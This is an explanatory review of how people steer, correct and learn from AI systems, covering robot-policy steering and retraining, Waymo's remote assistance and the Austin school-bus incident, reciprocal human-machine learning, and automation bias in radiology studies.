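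Zou and colleagues trained three policies to put bread into a pot or into the left or right slot of a toaster. The written instruction was the same for all three destinations, so only the user's guidance could tell the robot which one to use. The table shows average progress on the task:

| Policy | No steering | Steered to left slot | Steered to right slot | Steered to pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
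| π0.5 | 59.6% | 77.5% | 72.4% | 89.8% |
| Diffusion Policy | 46.5% | 71.3% | 64.8% | 58.0% |
| FastWAM | 46.2% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 52.3% |

Steering helped in every case. The robot followed the user's guidance in 97 to 100% of interventions, but progress was still well below 100%. Both can be true because guidance-following is measured only on what the user specified. If the user draws a line to the left and the gripper moves left but drops the bread, the robot has followed the guidance.

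Users also seem to have needed more than drawings. Across the nine combinations of policy and destination, they intervened an average of 3.3 times per trial and gave an average of 2.3 drawings and 2.1 rough directions. If they gave at most one of each per intervention, they used both in about a third of interventions. A direction such as "down" can supply some of the depth information that a drawing lacks.

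Six people who had never used RoboPrompt tried it after a five-minute introduction. They made about as much progress as experienced users but had to step in more often. Zou and colleagues think this is because experienced users knew the policy well enough to prevent failures, while newcomers had to recover from them. The tests used a simple gripper, and RoboPrompt can't yet control a hand with several fingers.

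### Training on corrected runs

Steering corrects only the current movement, so the robot may need the same help again. *PPGuide* (2026) contrasts steering with retraining the policy on corrections. The best-known retraining method is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011.

DAgger addresses a weakness of learning from demonstrations, which may not show a robot how to recover from mistakes. If the expert never drops the bread, the demonstrations don't show how to pick it up again. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps, but its first mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it gets every later step wrong. It would get about 37 steps wrong on average, compared with one if it could recover immediately after each mistake.

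To teach the policy to recover, DAgger repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs its current policy.
2. An expert supplies the right actions for the situations the robot gets into.
3. The software adds these examples to all the earlier ones.
4. The policy trains on the combined set.

In the original method, the expert labels situations but doesn't have to take control. In a later version, HG-DAgger, a human driver takes over whenever the car is in an unsafe state, and the driver's actions become the new examples. Wan and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger also uses the moments when the driver took over to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, so the trained policy can flag similar situations by itself.

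RoboPrompt collects new training examples from runs that a user steered by drawing, so the user needs no special equipment to control the arm. Zou and colleagues tested this on the tasks of inserting bread, hanging up a cup and pushing a ball along a route. After two or three rounds of retraining, the average success rate of π0.5 rose by 15.5%, and the average number of interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60. For inserting bread alone, the average success rate of the three policies rose by 21.3%, and interventions fell from 2.60 to 0.47. These gains come from steering and retraining together, so they don't measure the effect of drawing alone.

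A successful run can still be a bad training example. The user may have steered too far left, then too far right, and made the gripper close several times before it caught the bread. Such runs contain similar images with conflicting actions. If one image is paired with a movement 2 cm left and an almost identical one with a movement 2 cm right, a policy that learns the average will not move, and one that learns both may jitter.

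Zou and colleagues therefore give each successful run a score and keep only those below a threshold:

score = difference from the closest expert run + λ × max(0, length / typical expert length − 1)

The first part of the score matches the steps of the two runs and adds up the differences between the policy's internal features at the matched steps. The second part penalizes long runs. If experts typically take 200 steps, a run of 300 adds 0.5λ to the score and a run of 180 adds nothing. The data for the next round is half selected runs and half original demonstrations.

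In a test with 20 successful runs per training set, policies trained on the selected runs made more progress on all three tasks than policies trained on randomly chosen ones. Training on the random runs also increased jitter. But the filter favours runs that resemble what experts did, so it may discard unusual recoveries that the demonstrations lack. The threshold has to be loose enough to keep some of these.

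### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has people advise its cars remotely. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that these people see live video from the car's cameras, which they can rewind, and a 3D picture of what its software has detected around it. They mostly answer questions from the car, such as which lane a row of traffic cones is meant to close. They can also mark lanes as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path.

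The car's software decides whether to follow the advice. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, gives the example of a car that delayed taking a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Unlike an arm running RoboPrompt at γ = 0, the car should never follow a path just because someone drew it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 35 miles per hour, a car travels 2.3 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.9 metres in 250.

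The person's response time matters much more. According to McNamara, the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If the video and the answer each take 250 milliseconds and the person needs three seconds, a car moving at 35 miles per hour travels 55 metres before the answer arrives. Remote advice is therefore too slow to prevent a sudden collision, and McNamara says Waymo does not use it for that. It can work when the car is stationary, or when the software can keep driving safely without an answer.

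### Senator Markey's report

Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, matches Waymo's account on most of the facts, but its conclusions are less reassuring.

| Subject | Waymo's account | Markey's report |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the agents | They give advice and don't drive | They have significant power over the cars |
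| Delay | About as long as a blink | Two-thirds longer for agents abroad, with no federal standard |
| Driving licences | Every agent must have one | Agents abroad, about half the total, need only a local licence |
| How often cars need help | Confidential | All seven companies refused to disclose it |
| Bad advice | The car can reject it | A school bus incident casts doubt on this |

The report's argument about delay is only partly convincing. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Waymo's agents do not steer or brake. According to the report, nobody has established how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The argument applies more directly to Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

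The lack of figures on how often cars need help is a stronger complaint, because the number of staff is a poor guide to that rate. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each request took an agent ten seconds, 70 agents could answer 25,200 an hour, or about one per mile. The actual rate of requests may be far lower. McNamara says that requests per mile have fallen and that the software resolves the vast majority before an agent answers, but nobody outside the company can check this without the figures.

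Whether the agents count as drivers depends partly on what "driver" means. Safety researcher Phil Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that they are remote drivers "in a very real sense", although they don't have full control of the car. An agent who never touches the steering can still determine whether a car moves, as happened in the incident that Markey's report cites.

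### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gave a preliminary account of the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The incident happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

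A Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. Another vehicle passed the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and nobody crashed. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that other vehicles prompted the car's question, but the NTSB's account gives only the order of events.

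Markey asks in his report whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old information. Both explanations are less likely because the agent was in the US, while Waymo's local-licence rule and longer delays apply to staff abroad. The NTSB's account, published in March 2026 before the board had determined the probable cause, doesn't explain why the agent answered "No".

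Waymo's cars had also passed school buses because of a fault in their own software, a problem that better answers from remote staff would not fix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the US road safety regulator that cars sometimes stopped for a bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove on. The company finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident in Austin. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents known to the regulator happened after November 2025 and that the regulator has now opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

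The Austin incident shows a weakness in relying on the car to reject bad advice. To reject the answer, the software would have needed to know the same fact it had requested. It can more easily reject a path that a cyclist is about to enter, because it can detect the cyclist itself.

Suppose the software gives a 90% probability that the bus has active signals, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After the answer "No", the odds that the signals are active are

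(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.18

which is a probability of about 16%. The software would be right to think that the signals are probably off, but a 16% risk of driving past children boarding a bus is still far too high. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer.

One remedy would be to keep the car stopped until a second agent confirms the answer. If the two agents made mistakes independently, two answers of "No" would reduce the probability to about 0.4%. But their mistakes might not be independent, since both agents could be looking at the same unclear video. The interface could also require an agent who answers "No" to mark the bus's lights and stop arms on the image, which would at least make the agent look for them.

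## How users and models learn from each other

If Waymo's agents had to mark a school bus's lights on the image, their marks could become training examples for the car's software. After marking many images that the software sent them, the agents might also learn which camera angles make flashing lights hard to see.

A two-way learning loop is a repeated exchange that meets two conditions:

1. The model's later outputs change because of what the user did.
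2. The user's later judgments or methods change because of what the model showed.

In Cellpose 2.0, correcting one image changes how the model outlines cells in the next. Pachitariu and Stringer did not test whether the annotator also began to judge cells differently. People who practised with Explanation Navigator got better at judging explanations, but their answers didn't change the credit model.

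Learning how to use the tool isn't enough to meet the second condition. The physician who corrected 933 hearts in RootPainter3D probably became quicker with the brush, but that doesn't mean they learned more about where the edge of a heart lies. A good test is whether the change in the user would still show if they did the same task with a different tool. A user who trusts the model less after correcting it hasn't necessarily learned anything about the task either.

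Dov Te'eni and colleagues (2023) named the idea in *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning*, a paper on classifying messages. They drew on theories of how pairs of people learn together. The expert stays in the loop both to improve the model and to keep learning from it. An earlier paper by the same group, *The Design of Reciprocal Learning Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), applied the idea to software for detecting threats on social media.

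### Measuring both sides

In *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, Boukhelifa (2018) argues for studying both the algorithm's behavior and the system's usefulness to people, because people and the algorithm adapt to each other. To see how the model has changed, researchers can run the old and new versions on the same new cases that nobody has corrected. To see how users have changed, they can ask them to judge new cases without the model's help, before and after working with it.

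Measuring how much users learn from a model also requires a comparison group, because people improve with practice. Suppose radiologists who work with a model go from 70% to 80% correct on scans they judge without it, and similar radiologists who practise without the model go from 70% to 76%. Only four of the ten points are then due to the model.

Researchers could also check whether what the user learned improved the model. They could train one copy of the model on a user's first 20 corrected images and another on the last 20, with the images in random order. If the second copy does better on new images, the user has probably become a better teacher.

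Few studies measure how users and models learn from each other. *Cognitive Twins* (Hwang, Ilyasa and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of "mutual development" between a learner and a model of the learner's thinking, built by software from the learner's journals. The seven-week study of 40 people tested only how faithful the model was, not whether the learners developed. The model's accuracy score (F1) rose only slightly after people refined it, from 74.57% to 75.48%.

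### Musicians and their gestures

The clearest example of users and models learning from each other comes from music. In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) observed people using the Wekinator, a program that learns to turn gestures into labels or sounds. The user makes gestures, tells the program what each one should produce, then tests and corrects the model in quick rounds, as in Crayons.

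One study covered seven composers over ten weeks, 21 students doing a course assignment, and one professional cellist with sensors on her bow. The students retrained their models an average of 4.1 times per task. Ten of them reported learning to give examples that expressed their intentions more clearly, for instance by tilting a motion sensor all the way instead of halfway. This changed what they taught the model as well as how they operated the interface, though the skill may be useful only with systems of this kind.

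The cellist went further and changed how she played. Her model kept confusing two bouncing bow strokes, spiccato and ricochet. When she re-examined her playing, she found that her spiccato was too much like ricochet. After she adjusted it, she could train a better model, and the cello sounded better too.

This example involves only one cellist, and the study had no comparison group. A teacher or a recording might have revealed the same problem. The researchers also did not train models on the students' early and late examples to check whether the late ones were better.

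The study also shows why accuracy on the user's own examples is a poor measure of progress. The researchers compared the cellist's ratings of her models with their cross-validation accuracy, which is measured by repeatedly holding back some of the training examples as a test. The two were negatively correlated in four of six tasks, with coefficients between −0.44 and −0.74. The cellist discovered problems with her models by playing. In an early model of bow position, for example, every training example of one class had the wrong label. The examples were easy to fit, so the accuracy was high, but the model was useless.

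### Editing the same explanation

A musician can only infer from the model's responses what it has learned. CoExplain, the system in *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), instead shows the model's rules as a flowchart that both the user and the software can edit. It predicts things like house prices from tables of data, so the user edits the explanation directly on the flowchart, not on a picture of the input.

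Suppose a user writes that a house is expensive if its quality grade is at least 8 and its living area is at least 2,000 square feet. The software converts this rule into a small neural network. Each test gives a value near 1 if the house passes easily and near 0 if it clearly fails, and the network combines the two values p and q as

p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

When p = 0.9, the result is 0.7 if q = 0.8 and 0 if q = 0.1. The thresholds of 8 and 2,000 are now parameters, so training on real sales can adjust them, perhaps moving 2,000 to 2,150. The software then turns the network back into a flowchart and displays it beside the user's version. The user can accept all or some of the changes.

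Training can also add or rearrange rules. To keep the result recognizable, the loss penalizes predictions that differ from those of the user's flowchart and the number of edits needed to turn that flowchart into the trained one. Users set the strength of both penalties with sliders.

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 43 people to read the rules, edit them alone, or edit them with CoExplain. To create a disagreement between the person and the AI, they also showed everyone a guideline rule that came from different data than the AI's training data.

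| Measure | Read only | Edit alone | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy in predicting the AI, without seeing its rules (range over three tasks) | 61–67% | 81–89% | 81–84% |
| AI's accuracy on data matching the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| AI's accuracy on its original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Edits separating the AI's rules from the guideline | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
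| Editing time | None | 7.2 min | 3.4 min |

The first row concerns the user and the next three concern the model. People who write the rules can predict the AI because it now follows those rules, so they may have learned nothing from the model. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." If CoExplain's suggestions had taught people much about how the AI worked, you might expect its users to predict the AI better than those who edited alone, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

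Interviews provide the better evidence that users learned from the model. A pharmacy student who had expected age to be important for heart disease said, "now I see age isn't a strong factor". To test whether she had learned something true, the researchers could have asked her to judge new patients without the AI, both before and after the session.

Chen and colleagues also estimate that it would take 16.3 minutes of labelling examples to match what users achieved in 3.4 minutes of editing. This comparison favours editing, because the users already had the guideline rule in front of them and copying it would have brought the AI close to the target. An expert who had to work out the rules first would need longer to edit.

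### Teaching soccer tactics

In another recent study, *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, Kim, He and colleagues (2025) deliberately kept the user's side fixed. They had 20 experienced soccer players teach tactics through a mixed-reality headset, which showed virtual players on a real lawn. Participants acted out a tactic, such as luring a defender away from the goal, while explaining it aloud. A vision-language model then turned the recording into a program.

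The system showed what it had learned through a flowchart of the program's decisions and an avatar that acted out the tactic while explaining its moves. Users could mark a wrong step on the flowchart or put an X on the field where the avatar should have gone, and say what to change.

To measure completeness, each user drew the correct flowchart, and the researchers calculated

completeness = 100 × (correct boxes and arrows the system included) / (all boxes and arrows in the user's chart)

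If the user's chart has ten boxes and arrows and the system's chart includes seven of them, completeness is 70%. Adding two of the missing ones raises it to 90%. Unnecessary steps in the system's chart don't lower the score. However, five of the 20 users found that the charts became hard to read as they grew, often because of redundant steps.

After feedback, completeness rose by an average of 16.68 percentage points. Most people gave one round of feedback, three gave two and one gave none. The average covers only 12 of the 20 users, and the effect varied a lot (standard deviation 36.54 points). A separate score for how well the avatar performed the tactic rose by 6.87 points, which was not significant (p = 0.10). Seven users saw no improvement on either score. One player ended their feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", and the system cut the program short.

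Kim and colleagues asked people to stick to their original tactics even if they thought of better ones while watching the avatar. This made the scores before and after feedback comparable, but the study therefore can't show users and the model learning from each other. The players might well have had something to learn, since nine of the ten whose first programs scored above 80% on either measure had explained the purpose of their actions. A player who noticed what the system had misunderstood might explain the next tactic better.

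### Learning chess from AlphaZero

People can also learn from a model without correcting it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero uses but human players don't. A chessboard suits this kind of teaching because the input (the position), the output (the recommended move) and the player's own answer all appear on the same squares.

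The method has four steps:

1. The researchers take positions where AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another and compare its internal activations for the two. They look for a concept, which here is a direction in those activations that consistently gives the preferred line a higher score.
2. They check whether the concept is new by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games.
3. They check whether it is teachable by training another network on example positions and testing it on new ones.
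4. They show the best examples to human experts.

For example, in the first step, suppose the activations are (2, 5, 1) for the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) for the other. The direction (0, 1, 0) scores the preferred line higher, 5 to 3. If it also does so in many other positions, it may represent an idea that AlphaZero uses.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on further positions. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary. Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and a comparison group that studied other difficult positions would help separate the effect of the new concepts from that of ordinary practice. AlphaZero's parameters did not change, so only the players learned.

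People may have a lot to learn this way. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess model, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65% in deeper layers. An interface that let people correct only familiar concepts might therefore miss much of what determines the model's moves.

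### Why image generators are harder to learn from

Someone using an image generator gets a new picture after each change, but often can't tell whether the wording, a setting or chance changed the picture. Chess players get clearer feedback because they can test an idea by seeing whether it wins games.

*How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* argues that extra controls, such as editing part of a picture, give artists more power over the result but no understanding that transfers to other tools. This is reasonable, but the paper starts from this claim, and its experiments did not measure it. Researchers could test it by having one group practise with the controls and another with prompts alone, then asking both to predict what an unfamiliar generator would do.

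In the paper's interviews with eight artists and hobbyists, most learned through trial and error, and unfamiliar terms made learning harder. One person said, "I don't know what half of these things mean". In a survey of 159 people, third-party tutorials were the most popular way to learn, followed closely by experimenting. The researchers then gave 17 people a simple guide to how image generators work. The guide could help them understand how the AI interpreted a prompt and decide what to try next, but many still preferred to experiment because they felt guidance might limit their creativity.

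A project at Stanford, where Agrawala works, instead tries to give people and generative models shared concepts. If an artist and a model shared a concept of "dramatic lighting", the artist could predict how asking for it would change the picture. The model could learn the artist's meaning from corrected pictures, and the artist could learn the model's from examples that have the property and near misses that don't. The grandmasters also learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples, but chess moves are easier to check than a picture's mood.

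### When the user's target moves

A model's output can come to match what its user wants because the user has changed their goal. Twelve of the 21 students in Fiebrink and colleagues' study changed the gestures they planned to use, either because the model couldn't learn the original ones or because it did something unexpectedly useful with new ones. Some users practised the gestures that worked, as they would practise an instrument. The researchers describe these users as trying to shift the standard for judging the model in its favour.

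This is fine for someone designing a musical instrument, who can pick any gesture that sounds good, but a radiologist has to mark where the tumour actually ends. If she gradually starts drawing edges where the model puts them, her agreement with the model will rise even if the model hasn't improved.

After CoExplain repeatedly removed age from a participant's rules for predicting house prices, the participant said, "maybe I should just follow the AI and see." The participant may have been learning from the AI or giving in to it, and agreement with the AI can't show which. In an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, people edited rules with an accuracy score on the screen. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, "the less I used logic".

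Researchers could detect drift by having the user label a set of images before working with the model and again afterwards, without seeing the model's output either time. Suppose the results are:

| Model | Agreement with the user's first labels | Agreement with the user's later labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before corrections | 80% | 86% |
| After corrections | 84% | 92% |

Comparing the first model with the user's first labels and the last model with the later labels shows a gain of 12 points. Measured against the first labels alone, the model improved by only four points. The original model also scored six points higher against the later labels than against the first, because the user's labels had moved closer to its outputs.

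The later labels could still be better. The cellist changed her target when she changed her bowing stroke, and the improved sound was a good reason to think she was right. For a tumour, a biopsy or a panel of doctors who hadn't seen the model's outlines could provide similar evidence.

### Counting the model's opinion twice

Even if the user's target stays the same, the model may learn the wrong amount from the user's feedback. Suppose software tells a doctor that a patch is 80% likely to be tumour, and the doctor looks at the patch and also says 80%. If the software treats this answer as independent evidence, it will become more confident, although the doctor may only have repeated the software's estimate.

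Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, correct for this by assuming that people combine the displayed estimate with their own knowledge according to Bayes' theorem. The software can then divide out its own contribution:

strength of the user's own evidence = odds in the user's answer / odds the software displayed

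If the software estimates a probability of 80%, its odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the doctor answers 90%, the doctor's odds are 9, and the doctor's own evidence has a strength of 9/4 = 2.25. The software should multiply its odds by 2.25, which gives 9, or 90%. If it multiplies them by 9 instead, it gets 36, or 97%. If the doctor answers 80%, the doctor's own evidence has a strength of 1, so the estimate should stay at 80%. Multiplying by the doctor's odds of 4 would raise it to 94%.

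Daee and colleagues tested the method on text. They recruited 48 people, and analysed the answers of 45, to judge how useful each of 70 keywords was for predicting the star rating of a kitchen product from its reviews. People answered by moving sliders. For 23 of them the sliders started at zero, and for the other 22 they started at the model's own estimates. The table shows the mean squared error on new reviews, where lower is better:

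| Sliders started at | No feedback | Feedback at face value | Model's influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.835 | 1.749 | Not applicable |
| The model's estimate | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

Removing the model's influence increased the benefit of the feedback from 0.091 to 0.130, about 43%, and improved the predictions for all 22 people. The sliders' starting positions had clearly affected some answers. For example, the model gave "heavy" a 20% chance of being useful. People who saw this estimate gave an average of 36%, while those whose sliders started at zero gave 52%.

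The correction depends on how people actually use the estimate. If a doctor ignores the displayed 80% and arrives at the same figure, the agreement is real evidence, but the software will discard it. Ten of the 22 people said they hadn't paid much attention to the model's estimates. The method still helped every one of them, perhaps because the estimates had influenced them more than they realized. The experiment had only one round of feedback, so it doesn't show how the error builds up when a model repeatedly retrains on answers it has influenced.

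Masks raise the same problem, since Cellpose 2.0 also trains on the outlines that the annotator leaves unchanged. Some may match what the annotator would have drawn, but others may only have looked acceptable. Daee and colleagues' formula doesn't apply directly, because the annotator gives no probabilities. But the software could hide the model's outlines for a small random sample of cells and ask the annotator to outline those cells from scratch. If the annotator's outlines differ from the model's more than the annotator's corrections would lead us to expect, the accepted outlines should count for less in training.

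## Why people miss errors or correct them wrongly

A person who reviews a model's outputs can leave errors in place or add new ones. Human review can fail in four ways:

1. The person doesn't notice an error.
2. The person notices it but leaves it.
3. The person replaces it with another error.
4. The person changes an output that was right.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors. A reviewer notices 80 of them, tries to correct 75 and gets 60 of those corrections right. Of the 40 errors that remain, the reviewer overlooked 20, left five alone and corrected 15 wrongly. All three kinds look much the same in the final results. Similarly, Waymo's remote agent in Austin answered "No", and nobody outside Waymo can tell from that answer whether the agent overlooked the school bus's lights or misread the question.

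Whether the reviewer helps overall also depends on how many right outputs they spoil. If a is the model's accuracy, c the share of errors that the reviewer corrects properly and s the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils, then

accuracy after review = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

For a reviewer who catches 60% of errors but spoils 5% of right outputs, this gives:

| Model's accuracy | Errors fixed per 1,000 outputs | Right outputs spoiled per 1,000 | Accuracy after review |
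|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 40 | 88% |
| 95% | 30 | 47.5 | 93.25% |

The reviewer improves the first model and harms the second, which has fewer errors to fix and more right outputs to spoil. The gains and losses balance when

a = c / (c + s) = 0.6 / 0.65 ≈ 92.3%

These rates are invented, but real ones can be similar. In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. At those rates, editing would stop helping once about 87% of the concepts were already correct.

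The formula weights all mistakes equally. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary second examination, so a reviewer who catches tumours the model missed could be worth having even if they lower overall accuracy.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

People can miss something very large while looking for something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists didn't see it. The paper suggests AI could help by highlighting everything unusual in a scan. But highlighting also gives radiologists a reason to spend less effort on the rest of the scan.

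That is one cause of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Medical images are well suited to studying it because researchers can deliberately give the people reading the images a wrong suggestion and see how they respond.

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

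| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The study compared accuracy under wrong suggestions with accuracy under correct ones, not with unaided reading, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any benefit from correct ones. The system was simulated, and its 30% error rate may be much higher than that of a product in use. The figures are good evidence that wrong suggestions can sway experts, but they don't show how often this happens in a hospital.

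### Missing marks and false marks

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions on the images.

In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In 14 other cases, the AI had marked something suspicious although the woman did not have cancer. Despite these false marks, the readers raised fewer false alarms with AI, and their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

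A false AI mark may be easier to correct than a missed cancer, because the mark gives the reader a particular place to check, while a missed cancer is left unmarked, just like healthy tissue. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on one normal mammogram when they read it unaided, but only two did so with AI, even though the AI had drawn three marks on it. Those marks had suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance.

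Eye tracking showed only a small change in how the readers searched. For cancers that the AI missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked at the cancer but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

Taib and colleagues recommend setting the AI's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers without adding more marks. These aims conflict, since a lower threshold normally produces more marks. Readers took 25 seconds over cases with no marks and 34 seconds over cases with four or more. The researchers did not test a new threshold. All the readers worked without AI first, so the order could have affected the results.

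False marks can do more harm when the reader is a beginner. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Ten scans had at least one false mark. For the places the AI had wrongly marked, the table shows how often readers were certain that there was no aneurysm:

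| Experience | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Only the change among inexperienced readers was significant. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the false findings with AI, compared with nine without it. But AI raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%, and cut their average reading time from 228 to 164 seconds. The AI's marks therefore both helped and misled inexperienced readers the most. The very experienced readers gained little in accuracy but finished about 36 seconds sooner. With only three readers at each level, one unusually careful or careless person could change these percentages a lot.

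All three experiments contained far more AI errors than readers would normally see. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* (2025) describes a study with a more favourable result, in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent more time looking at the regions that contained lesions. So marks can direct attention to the right places or away from them, and the overall effect depends on how often the AI misses something.

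### Warnings, heatmaps and reading first

People may still follow an AI's wrong advice after being warned that it is unreliable. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for sonographers, reports that this happened with clinicians reading chest X-rays. People given only a general warning still don't know which answers to doubt.

Heatmaps have had better results. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, led a 2026 study that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes. Six radiologists rated 200 mammograms in three phases, at least a month apart. They worked without AI, then with its recommendations, and then with its recommendations and Grad-CAM heatmaps of the areas that had influenced it. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category. For half of the changed cases, the radiologists saw the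 recommendation before forming an opinion, and for the other half they saw it afterwards. The table shows how often the wrong recommendation swayed them:

| Help from the AI | Shown before their own reading | Shown after their own reading |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| Recommendation and heatmap | 17.8% | 17.2% |

The least experienced radiologists improved the most when they saw the AI's recommendation first, with their rate falling from 41.7% to 20.0%. The rate for the most experienced group fell from 30.0% to about 17%.

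The heatmaps may have helped less than these figures suggest. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of following a wrong recommendation shown first fell to 0.56 times their earlier value, which would correspond to a drop from 36% to about 24%. The radiologists also saw the heatmaps only in the last phase, after viewing the same mammograms twice.

Another problem is that the researchers changed the recommendations by hand. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered model, they could have contradicted the false recommendations and made them easier to spot. When a real model makes a mistake, its heatmap may highlight the same wrong area and make the mistake more convincing. A test with the model's own errors would show whether heatmaps still help.

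In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), Pesapane advises radiologists to form an opinion before opening the AI's output, which he describes as the easiest protection available. His own study suggests that this offers little protection by itself. Wrong recommendations swayed the radiologists in 65 of 180 cases when shown before their own reading and in 61 of 180 when shown after it. But reading first leaves a record of the original opinion, so a hospital can see when someone abandoned a correct answer.

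### When a reader sees the error but leaves it

Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up an aneurysm that the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was there, because of the legal risk. Another said that AI findings unsettle the doctors who refer patients, so a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to justify disagreeing. These radiologists could recognize a false mark and still act on it, so more training in reading scans wouldn't change their response.

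*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) measured a similar gap between judgment and action. Radiology residents worked from written reports of breast scans and saw an AI's estimate of the cancer risk, which was sometimes wrong. They chose a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the plan to follow the AI. If the interface had recorded only the category, they would have appeared to resist the AI in these cases. They chose a wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

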